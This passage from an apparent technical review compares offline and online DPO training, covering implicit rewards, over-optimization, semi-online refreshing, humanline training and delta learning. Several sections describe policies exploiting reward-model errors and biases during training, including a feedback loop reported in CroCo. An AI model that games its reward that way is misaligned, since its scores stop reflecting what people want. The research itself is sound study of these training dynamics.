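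In the more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, and tracked the models on that training data. In the Pythia run that they describe in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest. It had mostly widened the margins on pairs that were already in the right order.

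Their explanation is a simple threshold. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is higher by $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

At a beta of 0.1 and a $c$ of 10, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.313, where the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 73%. For a gap of one standard deviation in Yang and colleagues' data, that probability has to reach 99%. Annotators often disagree, so a model that predicts their individual choices with such confidence has probably overfitted. A developer who stops training at the lowest held-out loss will therefore leave many of these rankings wrong.

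It isn't clear that a developer should worry about low ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Low accuracy shows that DPO does not do what people often assume it does, but forcing accuracy higher can make the model's own responses worse.

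### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar data

The original DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues left open how well a DPO policy would generalize compared with an explicit reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both on the same preference pairs, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset. The explicit reward model did better in more than 90% of the comparisons on other datasets, where the DPO policy's implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

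The gap affected further training. Lin and colleagues had Gemma-2B write new responses, labeled them with either the explicit reward model or the policy's own implicit reward, and ran DPO again. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.1% after the first DPO run. After two rounds, it rose to 13.9% with labels from the explicit model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, separated two kinds of unfamiliar data, new wording and new subjects. They averaged accuracy over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

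| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Similar pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward does badly when the wording changes but can do better when the subject changes. The two studies disagree about similar chat pairs, for which Lin and colleagues found no consistent gap. The size of the gap therefore probably depends on the models and training settings.

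Razin's group isolated the effect of wording in a smaller experiment. They wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained models to prefer agreement. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had made the implicit rewards favor disagreement when the responses were paraphrased.

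DPO's implicit reward for a response can rise only if the probability of its exact tokens rises relative to the reference model. Tokens that could occupy the same position compete for probability, so making one word more likely can make its synonyms less likely. An explicit reward model instead computes its score from the hidden embedding of the finished response, which mostly reflects meaning.

This competes with the explanation Swamy and colleagues favored, that judging is easier to learn than generating. Razin and colleagues trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model, although the model that supplied the implicit reward could not generate a single correct route. So learning to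 judge through an implicit reward does not require learning to generate. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and generating may still explain Swamy and colleagues' finding that RLHF policies outperform DPO policies.

### Over-optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, each with seven values of beta, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

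As the policies moved away from the reference model, win rates rose, peaked and then fell. With a small beta, most models peaked after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest model was more resistant. IPO was less prone to over-optimization than DPO, as its bounded target would suggest. The curves fit the formula

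$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $R$ stands for quality, here the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the hump is better established than the exact formula.

The formula comes from an RLHF study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which trained policies against an imperfect reward model and scored them with a second reward model that stood in for people. Over-optimization occurs in both RLHF and DPO, but it may have different causes. An RLHF policy can exploit its reward model's errors, whereas Rafailov and colleagues attribute DPO's decline to how little its loss constrains the policy.

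DPO's decline is also hard to notice from training statistics. In the scaling study, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was a good predictor of a model's win rate. Penalizing length did not remove the decline, so longer summaries do not fully explain it.

### When a fall in likelihood does harm

Rafailov and colleagues offer a defence of falling likelihoods. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. If it has learned their distribution, the average log-ratio of the preferred responses is approximately

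$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[h_{\pi}(x,y_w)\big] \approx -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi),$$

which becomes negative as soon as the policy changes at all. Suppose the reference model writes two good summaries half the time each, and both appear equally often among the preferred responses. If training shifts the policy to 80% for the better one and 20% for the other, readers benefit, but the average log-ratio falls from 0 to −0.22. The probability could also move to a third summary that is better than both and appears in no pair.

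The scaling study partly supports this. Win rates rose at first as the preferred responses lost probability, and fell only after that loss passed a threshold. But the formula holds for bad changes as well as good ones, including the drop in Llama's probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%.

Whether a drop in the preferred response's likelihood does harm depends on where the lost probability goes, which the likelihood itself doesn't show. A request for advice has many good answers, so one of them can become rarer without much harm. Razin and colleagues suggest that this displacement is often benign in general instruction following, given how well DPO has worked there. When a prompt has few acceptable answers, as with an unsafe request that calls for a refusal, the lost probability is more likely to go to a bad one. To find out where it went, a developer has to sample new responses from the policy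 and judge them, a step DPO was designed to avoid.

### Recent repairs

Most fixes from 2025 and 2026 limit how strongly training pushes down the probability of rejected responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely. It concludes that the problem is their unregulated gradient rather than preference optimization itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) uses prior knowledge to soften the push and reports much less squeezing.

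*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimizer instead. It attributes squeezing to the downward push, which makes errors grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply. In the paper's theoretical analysis, sharpness-aware minimization, an existing technique that favors flatter regions of the loss, counteracts this growth.

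*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) replaces the DPO loss with three terms. The first directly raises the likelihood of the preferred response, the second penalizes very low probabilities for tokens in the rejected response, and the third increases the margin between the two responses until it reaches a set target. SLIME outperformed DPO and SimPO on two chat benchmarks, using three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. DPO used the same beta and learning rate for all three models, so tuning might narrow the gap.

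Removing the downward push altogether could be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated DPO's gradient into its upward and downward parts and found that the downward part shaped the model's behavior on unfamiliar data later in training. The downward part may be one reason DPO generalizes better than fine-tuning on good answers alone.

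## Controlled experiments comparing fixed and fresh data

A direct test of the fixed-data criticism keeps the loss the same and changes only the source of the preference pairs. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an influential early test of this kind in 2024 to find out why online methods do better even when the judge labeling the new responses was trained on the same fixed pairs.

### The DeepMind experiment

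Online training needs a judge that can label new responses immediately, so Tang and colleagues simulated one. They trained a model with 11 billion parameters on existing preference datasets and treated its preferences as the truth. They used this judge to relabel the original pairs, then trained the offline policy directly on them. For the online policy, they first trained a smaller preference model on the relabeled pairs. This model then chose between new responses from the current policy at every training step. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the IPO loss.

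The setup gave offline training some advantages. The offline labels came directly from the simulated judge, while the online labels came from an imperfect copy of it. The researchers also tried several learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths for offline training. For online training, they used only one combination of settings, which earlier work had tuned on the summarization data.

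The experiments compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither method could win just by moving further from it. They did not equalize compute, and online training uses more. Each policy's score was its win rate against a strong fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts, with the simulated judge picking the winners.

The four datasets covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat Arena, where users compare two chatbots. Both methods eventually led to over-optimization on all of them. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rates were higher on every dataset. The gap was widest for summarization and helpfulness.

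### Five explanations for the gap

Online training might do better simply because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When the pairs are shuffled, the new policy sees the same responses and labels, but they no longer match what it would write at that point in training. Shuffling removed most of the online advantage, except on Chat Arena, where training on the shuffled pairs came close to matching online training. Coverage alone cannot explain this loss, because the shuffled data contain the same responses.

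To test whether the original responses were too poor to learn from, the researchers replaced both responses in each pair with ones from a finished online policy that had a very high win rate. The simulated judge then labeled the new pairs. Offline training on these better responses barely improved the starting model. Pairs were more useful when at least one response came from the starting model, perhaps because a model learns little from comparing two excellent responses that it would not write.

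The online policies might also have benefited from a better classifier, since the separate preference model was more accurate than a policy of the same size. But a policy's accuracy did not predict the quality of its responses. Using their implicit rewards, the offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly and the online policies less than half, although the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy and win rate were almost unrelated. No policy could classify pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance, so even the online policies were probably far from optimal.

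To see whether the contrastive loss was responsible, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response in each pair. Online training still did better, again except on Chat Arena. But training on the shuffled online pairs now worked about as well as online training, so the order of the data seems to matter more when the loss also lowers the probability of rejected responses.

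The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters, but it did not close. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled pairs narrowed faster on two of the three tasks tested, so coverage may explain more of the difference in large models.

The experiment used IPO instead of DPO, and its models were small even for 2024. Tang and colleagues expect the results to hold for DPO because the two losses had behaved similarly in earlier tests. The simulated judge is a more serious limitation. It belonged to the same family of networks as the preference model that labeled the online data, so an online policy could have gained by exploiting quirks the two shared. Human judges might have found a smaller gap.

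### When fresh responses matter

The Chat Arena exception suggests that some tasks need fresh responses less than others. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that this need depends largely on how likely the reference model is to write good responses.

The experiments used rewards based on response length, which made true quality easy to measure. In one task, the best responses were very short, and the reference model rarely generated them. In another, the best responses were close to the average length in the dataset. The experiments trained policies with PPO and varied how many responses the policy generated before each round of updates. Each update used 64 responses. A policy that generated 64 at a time always trained on responses from its latest version, whereas one that generated 256 at a time made some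 updates on responses that were already a few steps old.

When the best responses were short, fresher data gave better results in fewer updates. When the best responses were of average length, freshness hardly mattered, and the runs with the freshest data were sometimes unstable. In a third task, short responses were again best, but Tajwar and colleagues had shortened most of the responses in the preference data so that they no longer resembled the reference model's. This mismatch made fresh data even more valuable.

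DPO followed the same pattern. An on-policy version, which used a reward model to rank the current policy's responses, beat both offline DPO and PPO on the two tasks that rewarded short responses. On the average-length task, all the methods did about equally well.

The student's email shows why this might be. If the model already writes a short apology with a new date half the time, fixed pairs can teach it to do so more often. If it almost never writes such a reply, it has to learn to do so gradually, and pairs collected at the start offer little help with the intermediate steps. Tajwar and colleagues expect ordinary preference data to resemble the harder case, because the preferred responses tend to be much longer than those a reference model usually writes.

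### Online AI feedback

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested online AI feedback, which is online DPO with a language model as the judge. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the three Google models they used, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. Three human raters compared the best online and offline policies on each task and scored their responses from 1 to 5.

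| Task | Online DPO won | Tie | Offline DPO won | Online score | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

On summarization, offline DPO's win rate fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. Online DPO also produced longer summaries, which raters often prefer, but its summaries still scored higher than others of similar length.

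These differences are large, but people labeled the offline pairs and PaLM 2-L labeled the online pairs. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from a more consistent judge instead of fresher responses.

The performance of online DPO depends heavily on the model that labels the responses. In summarization comparisons judged by Gemini Pro, online DPO beat offline DPO 82.1% of the time when PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, but only 46.7% with the mid-sized PaLM 2-S and 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS. Old responses with human labels were more useful than fresh ones labeled by a weak model. On the helpfulness task, however, a PaLM 2-S policy trained on labels from the weaker PaLM 2-XS beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time.

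Guo and colleagues also trained online DPO with labels from a fixed reward model instead of PaLM 2-L. This version won less than 30% of comparisons against the PaLM 2-L version, although both used the same loss and equally fresh responses.

### How fresh the data must be

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also wrote the responses for the offline runs. The same judge labeled the offline and online pairs. The runs differed mainly in how often training updated the model that wrote the responses to match the current policy. Offline DPO never updated it, semi-online DPO updated it every 5, 10 or 100 steps, and online DPO updated it at every step.

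They also tested Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method used to train many reasoning models. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Separate models were trained on math problems and on open-ended requests. For math, a program checked the final answers, and each DPO pair combined a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. For open-ended requests, a reward model scored the responses, and each pair combined the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two math tests, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 as the judge, and the Arena-Hard score with GPT-4o as the judge.

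| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
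| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved every score but achieved only about half of the available gain on the math tests and on AlpacaEval 2. On math, refreshing the responses every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them at every step. The differences among the semi-online and online methods on Math500 are small enough to be noise.

Results were less consistent on open-ended tasks, where refreshing every 10 steps nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but scored 7 points lower on Arena-Hard. An interval of 100 steps made training too unstable with the settings for this task, which used only 1,000 prompts, so a full pass took 32 steps. No single interval is safe for every task, because a policy can change a lot or very little in 100 steps.

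Tang and colleagues had already seen signs of this tolerance. Lightly shuffling their saved online pairs did not hurt performance, but more extensive shuffling did. Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO could reuse each batch of responses for eight updates with little loss, though PPO, unlike DPO, has a built-in correction for old data. *CoRe* (2026) describes a video-search system that developers retrain every week with semi-online preference optimization. Their experience also suggests that occasional refreshing can close most of the gap to fully on-policy training.

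Refreshing less often also saves time, because many machines can generate and score responses in parallel while training continues. A developer who finds online training too complicated can get much of its benefit from a few rounds of offline DPO, each with new responses.

#### What fresh data does not fix

Online training also caused problems. On math, Lanchantin and colleagues found that the models' word choices became much less varied in the online and semi-online runs, with both DPO and GRPO. In some runs, responses became so short that performance fell, and this was more likely when the reference model stayed fixed. On open-ended requests, responses grew longer because the reward model scored longer responses higher.

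Fresh labels also improve only what the judge rewards. Online DPO on open-ended requests alone reduced the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on math and open-ended prompts together raised it to 57.3%, close to the score from math alone, and still improved the chat scores.

### Recent results in both directions

Online training also often has the advantage of using more labels. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) removes this advantage by giving online and offline DPO the same number of evaluations. The models predict protein structures, and the score measures how closely a prediction matches the target on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 evaluations, the methods were about equal. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average of 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. The result comes from a single protein and may not apply to text, but it shows that spreading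 the same number of labels over training can make them more useful.

Offline DPO outperformed online DPO in *CroCo* (2026), which trained the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM and tested it on Danish tasks. The same reward model labeled the pairs for both methods. Offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting model. *CroCo* attributes the difference to a feedback loop in online DPO, in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases and the reward model then labels responses that exploit them even more.

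This loop is plausible, but a separate reward model does not always cause it, since Lanchantin and colleagues also used one and found a large advantage for online training. The quality of the reward model on the task could explain the difference. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) supports this idea. Its 0.5-billion-parameter annotator labeled responses for a 3-billion-parameter model, and a variant of DPO did better offline than online. The offline responses resembled those the annotator had learned from, while the online responses became increasingly different from them.

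Zhao and colleagues explain that a small change early in a solution can lead to steps that no recorded solution contains, because every token a model writes becomes part of the text it continues from. This may make fresh data especially useful for long reasoning tasks, but some developers of reasoning models and agents defend offline training. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) reports competitive results on difficult reasoning tests with offline reinforcement learning, and recommends it for models that are already strong. This fits the finding by Tajwar and colleagues that fresh responses matter less when good ones are already likely.

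Another reason to train offline is that an agent may take a long time to finish one research task, which makes sampling new attempts throughout training expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained a research agent with offline DPO on about 21,000 pairs of attempts. The starting model made the attempts and another model scored them, so the data matched the policy at least when training began.

### The loss or its usual data

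Most of this evidence points to the fixed data as the problem. Switching from fixed to fresh pairs improved DPO without changing its loss, and online DPO then did about as well as GRPO. Guo and colleagues found the same improvement with two other losses, IPO and SLiC. Human raters preferred online IPO 64.8% of the time and offline IPO 3.7% of the time. For SLiC, the figures were 71.4% and 1.6%.

Fixed data can harm GRPO too. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), an offline version of GRPO lowered a model's GSM8K score from 94.0% to 87.3%, while online GRPO left it at 93.7%. DPO scored 94.2%, but it used a tenth of the offline methods' learning rate and about a fortieth as many examples, so it may simply have changed the model less.

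The loss still affects how much damage fixed data does. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, shuffling hurt IPO on most datasets but did little harm to fine-tuning on preferred responses. The squeezing effect may explain this, since it is strongest for rejected responses that the current policy would rarely write, and shuffling makes these more common.

Measurements of likelihood displacement also suggest that the data and the loss interact. Lanchantin and colleagues found that preferred responses did not lose much probability in their online and semi-online math runs, and adding a term to raise it did not help. Tajwar and colleagues found that offline DPO lowered the probability of preferred responses in a Pythia model trained on AlpacaFarm but raised it in Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback. They attribute the difference mainly to the preference pairs, because the UltraFeedback responses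 come from models of different ability and are easier to tell apart. The larger size of Mistral-7B may also have contributed.

Pushing down the likelihood of rejected responses can help even with fixed data. Tajwar and colleagues found that offline DPO clearly outperformed fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model. If old pairs cause problems, abandoning the DPO loss might therefore make results worse, and keeping the loss but collecting new pairs would usually work better.

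These experiments don't address the criticism of DPO's objective, and a different method might still get similar gains from old data, as *Humanline* argues.

### Where the fresh labels come from

In these experiments, the fresh labels came from preference models, reward models, chatbots and a program that checks math answers. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) studies how to use scarce expert feedback efficiently, but in its test on alignment research the expert is another model, Claude Opus 4.5. In the study by Guo and colleagues, people labeled the offline pairs and judged the finished policies but did not label responses during online training.

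Guo and colleagues considered live human labels too expensive. They saw a model's behavior change after about 2,000 steps, which used 256,000 samples. If each sample were a pair that took a minute to judge, one person would need about two years of full-time work to label them all. Semi-online training would let people label responses in batches instead of instantly, but would not by itself reduce the number of labels.

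In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a model's numerical scores agreed with people's judgments more often than its choices between two responses did. Their method trained on the scores directly and outperformed online AI feedback.

Data labeled by a model may also be partly out of date. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the online policies wrote new responses, but the prompts came from the original datasets and the annotator did not change during training. The researchers acknowledge that users' questions and people's values can shift over time. A developer still has to notice when people want something different, but can then update the annotator by changing its written instructions. When the researchers told it to prefer very short answers, the policy's average response length fell from about 120 tokens to 40.

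## Experiments that keep the data fixed and change the method or the pairs

Fresh responses usually improve DPO, but developers may get much of the same benefit from old ones. PEPO, for example, outperformed DPO when trained on the same pairs. Other experiments change how training uses a fixed dataset, or which responses go into it.

### Humanline and the perception of probability

Liu and colleagues start from the part of prospect theory that KTO leaves out, its account of how people perceive probabilities. People tend to give too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to moderate ones, which prospect theory explains by saying that they distort cumulative probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a gamble has a 60% chance of winning $50, a 20% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. The cumulative probabilities are then 80% for winning at least $50 and 20% for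 winning $100. If a player perceives these as 80% and 30%, the $100 prize has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the $50 prize has the remaining 0.5 instead of 0.6.

The usual formula for the perceived probability is

$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^{\gamma}}{\big(a^{\gamma} + (1-a)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}},$$

where $a$ is the true cumulative probability. A $\gamma$ of 1 means no distortion, and most people's $\gamma$ is lower. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for gains was 0.61, which gives the $100 prize a weight of 0.26 and the $50 prize a weight of 0.35.

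As in KTO, a response's log-ratio replaces the amount of money in prospect theory. Liu and colleagues argue that each response should appear in training as often as people perceive the current policy to produce it. On-policy responses come closer to those proportions than responses from a better or worse model, which would explain why online training works well. Their argument would also mean that old responses can work as well as fresh ones if training uses them selectively.

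They turn this idea into two changes, which together make a "humanline" version of DPO, KTO or GRPO:

1. Every $k$ steps, copy the policy's weights into the reference model, just before the policy's next update.
2. Before calculating the loss, clip each token's probability ratio between the policy and the reference model to a fixed range, which was 0.22 to 4.48 in the experiments. Tokens outside the range do not contribute to the gradient.

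With a frozen reference model, the margin measures the effect of all training so far, and the gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows. Under the first change with $k = 1$, the margin measures only the effect of the latest update, so the weight usually stays near 0.5. The policy can then keep learning from pairs on which ordinary DPO would have slowed down, but the loss no longer ties it to the original model.

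### Humanline results

Liu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. The offline and online runs used the same reward model to choose the preferred and rejected responses, and about the same amount of training data. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4.1, with uncorrected win rates in brackets.

| Loss | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online | Online, humanline |
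|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1 (16.1) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.0 (23.0) | 26.8 (23.6) |
| KTO | 17.4 (14.1) | 22.2 (14.7) | 22.5 (19.5) | 22.8 (18.8) |
| GRPO | 15.5 (12.6) | 25.2 (18.1) | 25.1 (18.8) | 26.1 (21.6) |

Online training had 1.3 to 1.6 times the corrected win rate of offline training, and the humanline versions closed that gap without any new responses. The gains were smaller in uncorrected win rates, where humanline KTO barely improved on ordinary KTO, partly because its responses were about 15% shorter. For GRPO, humanline training on old data took less than a sixth as long as online training, but about twice as long as ordinary offline training.

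The online runs collected new responses every 32 steps and reset the reference model at the same time, so some of their advantage over the offline runs may come from the newer reference model rather than the fresher responses.

The fixed responses in this experiment came from a separate copy of Llama3-8B-Instruct, so they were on-policy when training began. This makes the test easier than one with responses from a different model, but humanline DPO did just as well with responses from Gemma2-9B (26.3%).

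The source of the responses mattered more when Liu and colleagues trained the larger Gemma2-27B. With responses from Gemma2-9B, humanline DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 67.5%, compared with 66.5% for online DPO, although online DPO led by 13 points without the correction. With responses from Llama3-8B, humanline DPO reached only 56.3%. Liu and colleagues found that a useful warning sign is a low probability of the original model writing the recorded responses. Results were significantly worse when they trained only on the quarter of the data with the lowest likelihoods, where the typical probability of a token was below about 70%.

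Liu and colleagues also tested old data in mathematics, training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO. GRPO normally samples new solutions at every step, but they sampled 64 times as many at once and used them for the next 64 steps. This made ordinary GRPO significantly worse. Humanline GRPO, trained on the same schedule, solved 59.3% of the test problems after 1,600 steps, the same as fully online GRPO. The model still received new solutions of its own every 64 steps, so the result shows that humanline GRPO works with somewhat old data, but not that it would work with a dataset that never changes.

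Updating the reference model at every step worked well for chat but made the mathematics runs collapse, for which intervals of 12 to 24 steps worked instead.

### Psychology or engineering

These results support the method much more than the psychological theory behind it. Liu and colleagues assumed that the distortions found with monetary gambles also affect how people perceive the range of responses a model might write. They did not measure this, and they acknowledge that the assumption may be wrong. A language model did the final judging, so the experiments also do not show that people found the responses more valuable.

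Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. Without these updates, performance was about as poor as with ordinary offline training. Liu and colleagues' psychological explanation is that the standard people use to judge a model changes as the model does. This claim is about people's reference point and does not depend on how they perceive probabilities.

Clipping was still necessary to match online training, and it is more closely connected to the theory. In their proof, Liu and colleagues imitate human perception by rejecting tokens with a random threshold. The threshold follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\gamma$ and 1, where $\gamma$ is the constant in the formula above and lies between 0 and 1. They derive clipping by allowing both parameters to vary and then letting both grow without limit, until the threshold is no longer random. Clipping is therefore a special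 case of their broader sampling method, but no value of $\gamma$ that describes human perception produces it. The random version follows the theory more closely but did no better than clipping in the experiments.

A simpler explanation is that clipping helps by keeping training stable, which is why PPO's designers introduced it. Limiting how much each token can influence an update would help with stability regardless of human perception. This explanation also fits the mathematics results, where the correct answer does not depend on perception. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter there because the model reasons in human language, but they did not test this. A better test would be to measure how people judge the likelihood of different responses, predict the best clipping range from those measurements, and compare it with other ranges.

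The experiments weaken the criticism of fixed data, whatever the explanation. Part of the damage that critics attribute to old responses seems to come from comparing the policy with an old reference model, which a developer can fix without collecting new labels.

### The gap between two responses

Another way to improve a fixed dataset is to choose better pairs. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the difference in quality between the two responses can be enough for a model to learn from, even when both are worse than the model's own responses.

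The first test counted bold section headings, which are easy to measure. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised the average to 81.1. When the response with two headings was preferred instead, the average fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three, it stayed at about 6.

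The model had learned that more headings were better and turned nearly every word into one. This shows that DPO can go beyond its data, but 81 headings are far too many. The pairs contained no information about when to stop adding headings, so the same property that lets a model surpass its examples can also lead to over-optimization.

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on a full chatbot. The developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, had built their preference data from the responses of strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model but replaced the response pairs. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote every preferred response, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote every rejected one. No judge scored the pairs. DPO on the new pairs raised the average score on 11 tests from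 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 after DPO on the original data. Olmo 3's developers later used the same idea.

The 3-billion-parameter model, however, was "weak" only on average. It beat the starting model on seven of the 11 tests and scored twice as high on MATH, a set of competition problems. Pairs written by Qwen models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters provide cleaner evidence. Training on them raised the starting model's GSM8K score from 76.0% to 79.8%, even though the better Qwen model scored only 66.2%. The average gain from these pairs was smaller, at 2.1 points.

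#### Why a bad teacher and a worse one can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. A student model learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a worse teacher, and each training step moves it towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The better teacher is closer to the truth, so the difference between the teachers points partly in the right direction. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors, which are usually almost unrelated to the student's errors when the data have many features.

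The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. Suppose the student misclassifies 20.5% of examples and the teachers misclassify 40% and 47%. If all three make unrelated errors, the student can lower its error rate only to 20.4% before the teachers' errors begin to outweigh the useful signal. If the teachers' errors point in exactly the same direction, they mostly cancel, and the student's error rate can fall to about 6%. This result favors pairing two models from the same family, as Geng and colleagues did.

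Geng and colleagues also trained the Tülu model on 21 datasets, one for every pairing of seven Qwen models. Performance improved with the gap in quality between the responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. The quality of the preferred responses mattered until it reached the level of the model being trained. The model got worse when trained on either of two datasets in which a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred responses and a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. Both kinds of response lost probability during training. They suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of responses much better than the model's own.

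### The quality of the preferred response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion with the same Tülu starting model. They used a reward model to sort several responses to each prompt into five levels of quality, then varied the preferred and rejected responses separately. On UltraFeedback prompts, improving the preferred responses from "low" to "best" raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best preferred responses and changed the rejected ones, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

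In a further test, they kept the preferred responses the same and widened the quality gap by using worse rejected responses, which added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Using better preferred responses while keeping the gap about the same added 7 to 9 points.

Their theory offers less support for this conclusion than they suggest. If the preferred and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the best DPO policy is

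$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Pan and colleagues point out that when beta is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected responses, this policy copies the preferred responses, and they conclude that it would be unreasonable to expect much better. But developers usually choose a smaller beta. Suppose 60% of the preferred responses have some good quality, compared with 40% of the reference model's. The policy's share is also 60% with a beta of 1, but more than 99.9% with a beta of 0.1. The formula therefore allows a policy to go far beyond its preferred examples, as the one with 81 headings did.

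No pair contained a response with 81 headings, so that result also contradicts another of their theorems, which states that DPO cannot change the probability of a response that appears in no pair.

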